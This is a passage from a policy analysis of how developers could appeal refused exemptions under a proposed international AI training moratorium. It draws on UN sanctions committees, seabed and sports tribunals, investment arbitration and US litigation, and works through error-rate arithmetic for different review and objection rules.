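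A success rate of 70% is high for any appeal, but the cases were unusual. The committee had listed many of these people in a hurry after 2001, and by the time they petitioned, the intelligence was often a decade old. Developers whose applications specialists had examined a few weeks earlier would be unlikely to succeed as often. The office is also fragile. One Ombudsperson, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer, resigned in 2021 over the lack of guarantees for his independence, and in 2024 his successor was still pressing member states to strengthen it.

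Under this model, the Canadian developer would write to an independent official. If that official recommended an exemption, it would take effect after 60 days unless every Council member agreed to refuse it. In the two-power agreement, neither China nor the United States could then stop the other's training runs by itself. Scher and colleagues designed their vetoes to give each country that power, and it is hard to see either government agreeing to give it up.

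A weaker version might be acceptable. The Security Council's permanent members agreed to reverse consensus partly because they could still take any case to a body where they had a veto. With the same exception, China could still veto the medical run. But where a Chinese inspector can now block the run by not signing, China would have to cast its veto at the Council, despite a written report from someone who had read the file and found the run safe.

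The harder objection is that a wrongly approved training run is more difficult to undo than a wrongly lifted sanction. If the committee removes a name by mistake, one person gets access to a bank account and can be listed again, whereas a dangerous model can be copied once it is trained. A rule under which silence favours the applicant is therefore much easier to defend for sanctions than for training.

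### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The International Seabed Authority is probably the existing organisation most like the review body. Mining companies need its permission to explore or exploit the deep seabed outside national waters. Its Legal and Technical Commission examines their applications and advises a Council of states. Companies can take the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber under Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Chamber consists of 11 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

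The ITLOS guide for litigants lists disputes between the Authority and a prospective contractor over "the refusal of a contract" among those the Chamber can hear. The Convention's section on these disputes sets no filing deadline. The company needs a state sponsor only to apply for the contract. After that it can sue in its own name, and the sponsor can take part in the proceedings. Disputes over what a contract means go to commercial arbitrators if one side asks, but ITLOS notes that these arbitrators cannot interpret the Convention itself.

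Nobody has yet used the Chamber to contest a refused contract. Its first contentious case came in 2026, when two sister companies, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, sued the Authority over an inquiry into whether they were breaking their exploration contracts.

Both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Another of its subsidiaries had asked the United States, which is not a party to the Convention, for permission to mine much of the same seabed without the Authority's approval. In March 2026 the Authority told NORI that it needed "specific attention to possible non-compliance" and asked three questions about such activities, with answers due by 31 May. NORI asked what procedure the Commission was following and on what legal basis. The Commission's chair replied that she could not answer until the Commission next met. NORI sued on 5 June. NORI's contract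 was due to expire on 22 July, and the same Commission had to advise whether to extend it.

The Authority argued that Article 189 of the Convention bars judges from reviewing its discretionary decisions. In its order of 18 July in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Chamber accepted that judges may not substitute their discretion for the Authority's, whether in assessing a contractor's conduct or deciding on an extension. But it held that due process is a separate legal duty, "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers". It also found that someone who loses the chance to take part in a decision usually cannot regain it, and that money may not make up for the loss.

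The judges refused to suspend the inquiry. They ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedure and its questions, so that NORI could give a proper answer in a reasonable time. The Council extended NORI's contract by five years soon afterwards. Antsygina thinks, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, that the order helped indirectly by requiring the Authority to consider the extension separately from the inquiry. The evidence for this is thin, since the Commission had already told the judges on 7 July that it would consider the extension under its usual criteria.

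A request for interim protection can put the applicant's own approval at risk, as it did in this case. On 29 June, at NORI's request, the Chamber's president called on both sides to do nothing that might frustrate a later order. The Authority's lawyers took this so literally that they advised the Commission to stop work on NORI's extension, with three weeks left on the contract. NORI then had to ask the judges to confirm that the Authority was free to approve the extension. The two sides settled the matter by letter within about ten days.

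The order is provisional, and the main claims were still undecided when Antsygina wrote. She takes seriously a complaint from Greenpeace's Louisa Casson that the lawsuit was a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from the American applications. She thinks the companies were really defending their rights but were also using the case as leverage, at a time when it took up attention the Authority could hardly spare. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) concludes that contractors need not wait for a final decision and can contest an unfair procedure while officials are still investigating.

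A chamber like this would help the medical developer. With Canada as its sponsor, it could complain that inspectors had refused the run without giving reasons or had ignored its evidence. The judges could send the case back with instructions to explain and reconsider, and could award damages for a breach of the treaty. NORI got its order 43 days after filing, well under the 71 days the medical run would take. But the judges could not approve the run or tell the review body that the model was safe.

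### Exemptions in sport

Athletes who need a medicine that anti-doping rules forbid can ask for a therapeutic use exemption. They must show, among other things, that the drug treats a diagnosed condition and will not improve their performance beyond a return to normal health. A developer seeking an exemption to train a medical model would similarly have to show that the model serves a medical purpose and will not be much more capable than that purpose requires.

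In anti-doping, the appeal route depends on who refused the exemption. An athlete refused by a national anti-doping agency goes to a national appeal panel. If the national agency grants the exemption but the sport's international federation will not recognise it, the athlete or the agency has 21 days to refer the matter to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which must review it. An athlete refused by the federation itself can ask WADA to review the case, or appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, normally within 21 days. The Court's panels hear the facts and the law afresh, and can replace the decision or send the case back. How much of a safety judgment an appeal body should reopen is a separate question.

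Sports arbitration doesn't require a government's help, because it rests on contracts rather than a treaty between states. Athletes accept the rules, including arbitration, as a condition of competing. A moratorium could similarly require developers to consent to arbitration when they report a training run, though states would still have to agree in the treaty to respect the results.

Neither WADA nor the Court appears to publish a count of appeals against refused exemptions, but the public awards suggest that athletes find such appeals hard to win. Robert Berger, a Canadian Paralympic shooter, took a beta blocker for his heart. The drug also steadies the hand, and in 2010 the Court dismissed his appeal because he could not show that it gave him no additional advantage. The medical developer would have the same difficulty proving, before any training, that its model will lack certain general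 abilities.

The anti-doping rules also handle delay well. If officials fail to decide a complete application in reasonable time, the athlete can treat the delay as a refusal and appeal. Neither draft moratorium does this for an exemption. The book treaty treats smaller runs as approved if officials don't respond in time, and the two-power agreement leaves the developer waiting indefinitely. Under the athletes' rule, a developer could not start training just because officials were slow, but it could appeal.

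### Investor-state arbitration

Investment treaties let a company from one member state bring a claim against another member state before arbitrators, without asking its own government. The company must usually try to negotiate for some months first, and some treaties bar claims after three years. It needs an investment in the country it sues, and that country can't be its own, so the Canadian developer could not use this route against Canada.

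UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had counted more than 1,300 known cases by the end of 2023. Investors won a little over a quarter of the finished cases, states won more than a third, and most of the rest were settled or ended without a ruling on the claims.

Arbitrators mostly award money and seldom order a government to reverse a measure. The closest parallel to a moratorium is Vattenfall's claim against Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations by 2022. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company with shares in several of them, began an arbitration in 2012. It received about €1.4 billion in a 2021 settlement, but the reactors still closed. Germany's constitutional court had by then twice ruled that the government owed the power companies compensation.

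Suppose the Canadian developer owned its cluster in a country that had an investment treaty with Canada, and that country's officials enforced the refusal. Arbitrators would probably be unsympathetic to a complaint about a ban that treated everyone alike. The developer's claim would be stronger if the host country had obtained an exemption for one of its own companies on similar facts. Even then the damages might be modest because, although the chips would cost about $64 million, the developer could still sell them or use them to run existing models.

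An investment treaty claim might also make the wrong state pay. The host country may have supported the training run and only enforced a refusal by an American or Chinese inspector. States that noticed this problem while negotiating the moratorium would probably exclude such claims. The developer could not sue the review body instead, since that body is not a party to any investment treaty.

### Approval, reconsideration or money

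| Route | Who may file | Deadline | Could order approval of the medical run | Could send the case back | Could award money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US appeal to the Under Secretary | Anyone directly and adversely affected | 45 days | Yes, for a refusal by American officials | Yes | No |
| EU action for annulment | The addressee, or someone directly and individually concerned | 2 months | No | Yes | Only in a separate action |
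| Seabed Disputes Chamber | A company with a state sponsor | None in the Convention | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN Ombudsperson | Anyone on the list | None | In effect, after 60 days, unless all members refuse or one refers it upwards | No | No |
| Court of Arbitration for Sport | The athlete, or the athlete's national agency | Usually 21 days | Yes | Yes | No, apart from legal costs |
| Investor-state arbitration | A foreign investor | Varies; three years in some treaties | Hardly ever | No | Yes |

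The speed of a remedy matters almost as much as what it is. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, then after about 18 months a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce as good a medical model as the refused run of 5×10^24. The developer could do the smaller run under the ordinary limit, without an exemption. An appeal that took much longer than that, as the Kadi litigation and the Vattenfall arbitration did, would be pointless unless the moratorium's limits on research had slowed the trend. The Ombudsperson's procedure, which takes about nine months without extensions, would still be worth using.

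The developer would most want an order to approve the exemption, but that is the order the United States and China are least likely to accept. A power that insists on a veto over each exemption will not let arbitrators in Lausanne overrule it. Both countries would give up much less by accepting orders to reconsider. If a Chinese inspector refused the medical run, a body like the Seabed Disputes Chamber could require China to explain and reconsider the decision, and China could then refuse again.

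Written reasons would sometimes be enough, because the developer could change its training data to meet a stated objection. If the real reason was an unrelated dispute, it would be harder to put in writing, and other governments would have a document to challenge. None of this would apply until the developer was refused, so the treaty would also need the anti-doping rule that unreasonable delay counts as a refusal.

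## How far should an appeal body re-examine a safety judgment?

Even a body that can only send a refusal back must decide how closely to examine it. Lawyers call this the standard of review. Judges may ask only whether officials followed the right procedure, or they may go as far as hearing the whole case again and making their own decision.

### From procedure to a fresh decision

The Seabed Disputes Chamber took one of the narrower approaches in NORI's case, reviewing the Authority's procedure but not its judgment. Judges who took that approach would not ask whether the medical model was dangerous.

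American courts usually also ask whether the decision was reasonable, and the International Court of Justice applied a similar test to Japan's whaling permits. Officials fail the American version, the "arbitrary and capricious" test, if they ignore an important part of the problem or give an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Triton, a company that wanted to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, relied on this test after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused its application. According to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the agency had called marketing plans "critical" and then left them unread for "efficiency". SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* records that in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a lower court had been wrong to find the refusals arbitrary. The justices saw no reason why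 the FDA could not extrapolate from data on other products. Inspectors who extrapolated from general chatbots to a medical model would probably pass the same test.

EU courts look for a "manifest error", meaning a plain mistake in the officials' assessment. In 2022 the General Court annulled the European Commission's classification of certain titanium dioxide powders, used as white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen. According to Chambers, the expert committee that advised the Commission had assessed one study of the substance without properly considering the density of the particles, which affects how much of a lung a given weight of dust fills. Mondaq reports that Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the higher court, recommended overturning the annulment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review but still upheld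 the annulment. By then the case was about five years old, and judges still disagreed about where checking a scientific assessment ends and redoing it begins.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which heard Robert Berger's appeal, makes a fresh decision. An equivalent body would study the medical developer's data, code and test results and decide whether the run was safe. It would need its own technical staff.

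If drafters choose a narrow standard, other courts may object. Caster Semenya, a South African runner, lost a challenge to athletics' testosterone rules in sports arbitration, and the Swiss supreme court then reviewed the result only on limited grounds. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that the Swiss review had not been rigorous enough. White & Case's *European Court of Human Rights delivers final ruling* explains that the judges gave weight to the fact that the arbitration was compulsory and to the civil rights at stake. A developer under a moratorium would also have no choice of tribunal, but a company's interest in training a model is weaker than an athlete's interest in her own body.

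### The same company before two courts

The wording of the safety test may matter more than the standard of review. In 2026 two American courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. In March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

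In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other 2–1. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

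Both courts could set aside an arbitrary decision, but they applied different statutes. The statute in the California case concerned the risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin found no basis for suspecting covert sabotage, even with maximum deference. The statute in the Washington case covered "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic, although the company had since resolved them. Judge Henderson dissented, objecting that the majority's reading of the statute would catch any contractor that openly enforces lawful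 restrictions the government dislikes.

If a moratorium asked only whether a model "could" acquire dangerous abilities, almost any refusal would survive a reasonableness review. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the Washington hearing, and no one could dispute that description of a model that does not exist yet. A test such as "likely to outperform these named public models on these named tasks" would give an appeal body something to check. The appeal body could also check for consistency. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the general unpredictability of AI could not justify singling out one company. Likewise, inspectors could not refuse the Canadian run for unpredictability alone after approving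 a similar American one.

### Deference or full review

Appeal judges usually know less than the specialists whose work they review. A treaty could require the appeal body to include specialists, but few people can judge a training run in advance, and many of them will have worked for a developer or for the review body itself. A full rehearing also takes time. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) lists timeliness and effort among the things that make human decisions fallible. Even a perfect judgment would do little for the medical developer if it arrived after 18 months.

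Caution is the other common reason for deference. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a policy institute that sides with the government, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses, but accepts that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. The argument from caution also supports deference only to refusals, because deferring to a mistaken approval would let an unsafe run go ahead.

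People who want full review worry about bias, capture and political refusals. The California case gives them some support. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation became final, that official emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Within a week, the government's account of the danger shifted from Anthropic interfering during an operation to Anthropic supplying a corrupted update. Judge Lin did not have to decide how safe Claude was to conclude that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

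Access to the reviewers' correspondence, along with a rule against conflicts of interest, may therefore catch a political refusal with less work than a new safety assessment would take, but it isn't dependable. The Washington majority saw a dispute over contract terms where Judge Lin saw retaliation, and an inspector told to refuse a run for trade reasons can write a plausible technical justification and send no revealing emails. A fresh hearing handles that kind of refusal better because the inspector's motive no longer matters. It does nothing about capture, in which reviewers grow too close to developers and approve too much, because no applicant appeals an approval.

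### A hundred applications

Suppose 100 developers each apply to exempt one training run, 20 of the runs are unsafe, and the reviewer judges each run correctly 90% of the time. On average, the reviewer wrongly refuses 8 of the 80 safe runs and approves 2 of the 20 unsafe ones.

If all 26 refused applicants get a fresh hearing before an equally accurate body, it approves 7.2 of the 8 safe runs, leaving 0.8 wrongly refused. But it also approves 1.8 of the 18 unsafe runs, which raises unsafe approvals from 2 to 3.8. If rivals instead challenge all 74 approvals, the body stops 1.8 of the 2 unsafe runs, leaving 0.2, but it also stops 7.2 safe ones, which raises the number of safe runs refused from 8 to 15.2.

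*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the general formulas. If each reviewer approves a share *p* of some kind of project, the share accepted is *p*(2 − *p*) when either of two reviewers can approve and *p*² when both must. Setting *p* to 0.9 for safe runs and 0.1 for unsafe ones gives the figures above. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) points out the same trade-off in voting rules, where a committee that requires a larger consensus approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

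| Procedure | Safe runs refused | Unsafe runs approved | Reviews after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no contest | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Every refusal appealed | 0.8 | 3.8 | 26 |
| Every approval challenged | 15.2 | 0.2 | 74 |
| Every decision reheard | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Two inspectors, both must approve | 15.2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Two inspectors, third body decides when they disagree | 2.2 | 0.6 | 118 |

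Having an equally accurate body rehear every decision achieves nothing on average, because it creates as many mistakes as it corrects. Appeals alone lead to the approval of 7.2 more safe runs and 1.8 more unsafe ones, so they are worthwhile only if approving an unsafe run is less than four times as bad as refusing a safe one. If it is more than four times as bad, appeals are harmful and challenges are worthwhile. This threshold equals the ratio of safe to unsafe applications, so it would be 19 if only 5 of the 100 runs were unsafe.

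An appeal body must be right about 96% of the time to do more good than harm if an unsafe approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, and 99.6% of the time if it is a hundred times as bad. Nobody could promise the higher figure with present science.

The two bodies' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since both would read the same file and rely on the same tests. Suppose the appeal body corrects only half of the first reviewer's mistakes, because those are the hard cases, but is still right 90% of the time overall. Appeals then reduce wrong refusals from 8 to 4 and raise unsafe approvals from 2 to 3. The threshold remains four, but the hearings achieve less. If the two bodies always made the same mistakes, appeals would change nothing.

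The last row of the table is the most useful for the two-power agreement, where American and Chinese inspectors must both sign. If both refuse, the refusal stands, and if they disagree, a third body decides. If the reviewers' errors are independent, this procedure makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, and the third body hears only 18 cases. It would also hear the cases where one power had a political reason to refuse. But Washington and Beijing would have to give up their vetoes in those cases, and they might accept that only for runs slightly above the limit, where a mistake is less dangerous. For a run at a hundred times the limit, an appeal body should probably be able to order only reconsideration.

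### Burden of proof and new evidence

The FDA refused the e-cigarette applications under a rule that it must reject a new product unless the company shows that the product meets a public-health test, as Perry, Wesneski and Chapla (2025) explain in *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA's Denial of Applications to Market Flavored*. A ban with exemptions would naturally work the same way, with the developer having to show that its training run is safe. If the appeal body reviewed the refusal only for reasonableness, the developer would also have to show that the refusal was unreasonable.

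A demanding burden of proof can make appeals safer. Suppose the appeal body approves a run only when it is nearly sure the run is safe, and so grants 60% of appeals for safe runs and 1% of those for unsafe ones. Wrong refusals would fall from 8 to 3.2, while unsafe approvals would rise only from 2 to about 2.2. Such appeals would be worth having unless an unsafe approval was more than about 27 times as bad as a wrong refusal. In a challenge, the outcome would usually depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer had to prove safety again, many safe runs would fail, and if the challenger had to prove danger before training, almost none would.

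An appeal body also needs a rule for who must show whether a procedural mistake mattered. Judge Lin would excuse an official's error only if it clearly had no bearing on the decision. By contrast, a company contesting the award of a federal contract must show a "substantial chance" that it would have won but for the error, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual*. If inspectors never read the medical developer's safety tests, the developer would much prefer Judge Lin's rule.

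Courts that review a decision for reasonableness normally look only at the evidence officials had. Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution* quotes a passage in which the justices in the FDA case refused to consider a study that postdated the applications. This rule stops applicants from saving their best evidence for the appeal, but it would disadvantage AI developers, who can produce new evidence quickly. The medical developer could train a smaller version within the limit and test it for dangerous abilities. It could then take the results back to the first reviewers under a short deadline, rather than to the appeal body.

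Even record-based review allows some new evidence. Judge Lin admitted a technical declaration as background on how Claude works, and the "very close" email as evidence of bad faith. A moratorium would need a broader exception for evidence of danger. If tests on day 40 show that the model can break into computer systems, a tribunal should not ignore them just because they came after the approval.

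### Secret evidence

A dispute over a training run would involve trade secrets, such as the developer's code, and intelligence, such as a government's reasons for suspecting the developer. Under the statute in the Washington case, the company receives the unclassified record, with protection for trade secrets, but only the judges receive classified material, according to the text on GovInfo. The court may never release that material to the company, according to FindLaw.

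Other tribunals let a representative of the excluded side see the material. At the US International Trade Commission, a company's outside lawyers can read a competitor's confidential documents under an order that forbids them to share the contents with their client. A rival state's outside experts could examine the medical developer's code on the same terms. Only a few experts could be given access, because an efficient training method would help anyone planning a secret run as well as competitors.

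When a case involves secret intelligence, Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for a person in closed sessions. Once they have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detainees must learn at least enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. The EU judges reached a similar compromise in Kadi's case.

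These arrangements depend on a government trusting the judges, which is easier when they are its own. China would not show an American arbitrator how it had learned that the Canadian developer was adding computer code to its medical data. It could tell the review body's inspectors about the claim without revealing the source, and they could search the data and produce evidence that everyone could see. If they found nothing, China would have to disclose more or drop the allegation. But under the two-power agreement as written, China's inspector could decline to sign instead.

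## How do objection periods work, and what happened in UN sanctions committees?

With an objection period, the review body announces that it intends to grant an exemption, and the exemption takes effect on a fixed date unless another member opposes it. Doing nothing therefore lets the exemption through, whereas an inspector who must sign every run can stop one by doing nothing. Diplomats call this a no-objection procedure. Neither draft treaty uses it for exemptions, but UN sanctions committees have used it for more than 20 years to decide who may do something that sanctions forbid. Each committee has the same 15 members as the Security Council and oversees one set of sanctions.

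### From circulation to release

The committee that listed Yassin Kadi now handles sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), a proposal goes through these steps:

1. The chair circulates the proposed decision to all 15 members and asks for objections.
2. Members normally have five full working days to answer. The chair can change the deadline in exceptional circumstances.
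3. If nobody answers, the committee has adopted the decision.
4. If a member objects, there is no consensus and the proposal does not pass. The chair can try to broker an agreement, and a member can take the matter to the Security Council.
5. A member that wants more time can place a hold, giving its reasons. The proposal is then pending, and other members can add holds of their own.
6. A hold can last six months, and the member must report its progress after three. It can ask for up to three more months in extraordinary circumstances, but any other member can refuse.
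7. The proposal passes when every holding member has lifted its hold, or when the time runs out.

A member can turn its hold into an objection at any time before the hold expires. The expiry date therefore ends holds by governments that have lost interest or cannot decide, but it does not stop a determined opponent. A hold also lapses when the member leaves the committee, but this affects only elected members, who serve for two years, because the five permanent members never leave.

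The committee varies the deadline and the number of objections according to what is at stake:

| Request | Time allowed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Money for basic expenses, such as food, rent and medicine | 3 working days | Only all 15 members together |
| Money for extraordinary expenses, meaning any others | 5 working days | Any member |
| Travel despite a travel ban | 10 days | Any member, or a country of transit or destination |
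| Adding a name to the list | 10 working days | Any member |
| Releasing assets frozen because of Osama bin Laden's listing | 30 days | Any member |

Basic expenses fall under reverse consensus, the rule the same committee applies to the Ombudsperson's recommendations. It suits small sums that people need to live on, because a mistaken release does little damage. The UN Security Council's *Assets Freeze* describes a similar split for Libya, where basic expenses go ahead unless the committee decides against them and extraordinary expenses need its approval. The Council applies the same split to Yemen.

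This split makes the classification of a request important. If an expense does not look basic, the committee's staff can refuse to start the three-day objection period until they have more information. An AI review body with a lenient track for medical models would also need someone to check which requests qualify, since developers would want to use that track.

### The Iraq committee

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. In 1995 the Council created the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds, under UN control, on food, medicine and other civilian goods. A supplier's government submitted each contract to a UN office. The office could approve contracts for goods on a fast-track list, mostly food and medicine, and sent the rest to the Iraq committee, where any member could place a hold.

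In one week in May, probably in 2001, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put another 24 worth $238.4 million on hold, bringing the total on hold to about $3.7 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq*. By late June 2002, 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion were on hold, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003).

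The United States placed about 90% of the holds, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. About 60 officials in the State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies examined proposed sales for possible military use, a more thorough review than any other committee member carried out. Their concern was reasonable, because Iraq had misled UN weapons inspectors for years and had effectively forced them out in 1998, so nobody on the ground could check whether it was rebuilding its weapons programmes.

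Members usually gave one of two grounds for a hold: the application lacked technical specifications, or the goods had a military as well as a civilian use. The contracts on hold in spring 2002 included:

- water trucks worth $34 million, until the supplier provided details of their composition and the weight they could bear;
- oil well equipment worth $9.2 million, including detonators and charges;
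- tyre-making equipment and insecticides worth $1.5 million, because of dual-use chemicals.

One suspicious item was enough to hold an entire contract, so harmless goods waited along with the doubtful ones.

The effect of the holds on ordinary Iraqis is hard to measure. The held goods included medicines, pumps, generators and water treatment equipment. From February 2002 the UN office sent members lists of the 10 to 15 most urgent items in each sector, which it considered essential to keep critical systems working. But Iraq's oil exports also fell that year from about 2.1 million barrels a day to less than one million, which cut the money available for imports, and committee members could not agree on why exports had fallen. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2005, the chairman said that the programme had improved conditions in Iraq and had also let Saddam Hussein steal billions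 of dollars.

The holds applied only to the legal trade. GAO estimated that Iraq earned $6.6 billion from smuggling and illegal surcharges between 1997 and 2001, and it could spend that money on goods the committee had never reviewed. A moratorium's review body would have a similar limit, because it could place holds only on training runs that developers declared.

### The Goods Review List

Before the Security Council adopted Resolution 1409 in May 2002, committee members could hold any goods not on the fast-track list. The resolution let Iraq import all civilian goods except those on a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses, and the committee would consider only the listed items in a contract. The change began as an American plan. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, reported that the Council adopted only part of it and that France, Russia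 and China had pressed for much broader easing.

UN weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then checked 1,860 of the held applications against the list. They found no listed items in 969 of them, worth over $1.6 billion, and the UN office approved those. These made up 52% of the applications checked but only 34% of their value, so larger contracts were less likely to be approved at this stage.

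This doesn't show that half of the holds were groundless. The hardest part of the list was a compromise, mainly between the United States and Russia, and it may have left out goods that American officials still thought dangerous. The inspectors had unanswered questions about another 753 applications, 40% of those they re-examined. Suppliers had left out information, so the members who complained about missing specifications had at least some reason to.

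The list sent the committee fewer and harder cases. The inspectors found listed items in only 193, or about 4%, of all the applications, old and new, that they reviewed in the second half of 2002. By the end of the year, the committee had finished with 74 of these and had turned down 53. Members also approved 5,888 of the 5,991 items proposed for a longer fast-track list.

The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1454 (2002)* adjusted the Goods Review List from 31 December 2002, less than eight months after the Council had adopted the list, and provided for regular reviews. A list of worrying AI training methods would need a good deal more updating than this list of trucks and chemicals did.

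### The North Korea committee

UN sanctions on North Korea ban whole categories of goods, which in 2018 included syringes, needles and wheelchairs. Aid groups must ask the North Korea committee for an exemption to send banned goods. *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls* (2019), from 38 North, a website about North Korea, found that approval took an average of 99 days in 2018 and 15 days in 2019. According to NK News, the committee approved 15 requests in 2018 and 38 in 2019.

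The committee had published guidelines for applicants on 6 August 2018, according to a United Nations press release, but they do not seem to have been enough to speed up approvals. That November, AFP's *US delays UN approval of aid for North Korea* (2018) reported that the United States was delaying requests for tractors, spare parts and plumbing supplies. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that her country was "going to take our time" over them, according to AFP's *US delays UN approval of North Korean aid requests*. Approvals became faster only in January 2019, probably more because of a change of attitude in Washington than because of the guidelines.

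38 North's researchers estimated that the delays led to at least 535 deaths in 2018. They assumed that each aid programme ran at half capacity while it waited, though nobody had measured this. They meant their figures to "reframe the thinking about sanctions", not to be a definitive count. They attributed 87% of the deaths in their model to a lack of funding and the rest to delays.

By March 2024 the committee had approved 99 requests since 2018, the vast majority of those it had received, according to the UN Security Council's *Chair's statement* (2024). It had also started to handle urgent requests and changes to existing exemptions within two working days. But a high approval rate is weak evidence that the procedure works, since the committee also approved most requests in 2018, after months of delay.

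Long holds came back in 2025. Seventeen aid projects waited for up to nine months, according to The Korea Herald's *UN sanctions waivers granted for 17 N. Korea humanitarian projects*. All were extensions of programmes the committee had already approved, each worth several hundred thousand dollars. The longest delay was as long as a normal exemption. Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN Security Council to grant sanctions exemption for humanitarian aid* (2026) attributes the delay largely to US opposition. The United States said it was worried that the aid could be diverted to the North Korean regime.

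The committee approved all 17 on 5 February 2026, two days after South Korea's foreign minister had asked the US Secretary of State for help. The decision had to be unanimous, according to an unnamed diplomatic source cited in Kim's Reuters report, *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea* (2026). A Russian deputy foreign minister later said publicly that the United States had lifted its hold, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026). South Korean officials had described the expected approval as a gesture to North Korea. Nobody reported that the projects had changed, so the reasons for both the hold and its release may have been diplomatic.

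Approvals have been rare since then. Reddy (2026), in *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children*, reported that a waiver on 18 September was the first the committee had confirmed in four months. The reason may be a lack of applications rather than the committee's decisions, since North Korea has been refusing international aid.

### A standing exemption

In December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which creates a standing humanitarian exemption from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. Specified organisations may provide funds, goods and services that are "necessary to ensure the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance" or that support basic human needs. They don't have to ask a committee, so no member can place a hold. For the ISIL and Al-Qaida regime, the exemption initially ran for only two years.

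Resolution 2664 exempts humanitarian aid from asset freezes but not from bans on goods. An aid group can therefore pay for its work in North Korea without permission but still needs an exemption to import a water pump.

A moratorium could have a similar standing exemption for a narrow class of training runs, such as safety evaluations that train an existing model further, up to a stated size. This would spare the review body many routine cases. But the whole safety judgment would be made when the class is defined, so a developer that found a loophole could use it without any other state having a chance to object.

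### How many objections should it take?

Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for vetoes, that the members of a 15-member council object independently, but that each now has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless run. If one objection blocks the run, it passes only when no member objects, which has a probability of 0.95^15, or about 46%. If blocking the run takes three objections, it also passes with one or two, and the probability rises to about 96% (0.463 + 0.366 + 0.135).

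Those figures make the rule of three look far better, but they leave out dangerous runs. Suppose that each member has a 30% chance of noticing that a run is dangerous and objecting to it. The council would then approve the following shares:

| Council and rule | Harmless runs approved | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 members, one objection blocks | 46% | 0.5% |
| 15 members, three objections block | 96% | 13% |
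| 15 members, six objections block | Over 99.9% | 72% |
| 15 members, all must object (reverse consensus) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2 members, one objection blocks | 90% | 49% |
| 2 members, both must object (reverse consensus) | 99.75% | 91% |

The six-objection row is equivalent to the book treaty's requirement of ten votes out of 15 if silence counts as a vote in favour.

Of the 100 applications in the earlier calculation, 80 are safe and 20 unsafe. If one objection is enough to block an application, the council approves about 37 safe runs and 0.1 unsafe ones. If three are needed, it approves 77 safe runs and 2.5 unsafe ones. The three-objection rule permits about 40 more safe runs and 2.4 more unsafe ones, so it is better unless an unsafe approval is more than about 16 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Many supporters of a moratorium would consider it much worse than that, at least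 for runs far above the limit.

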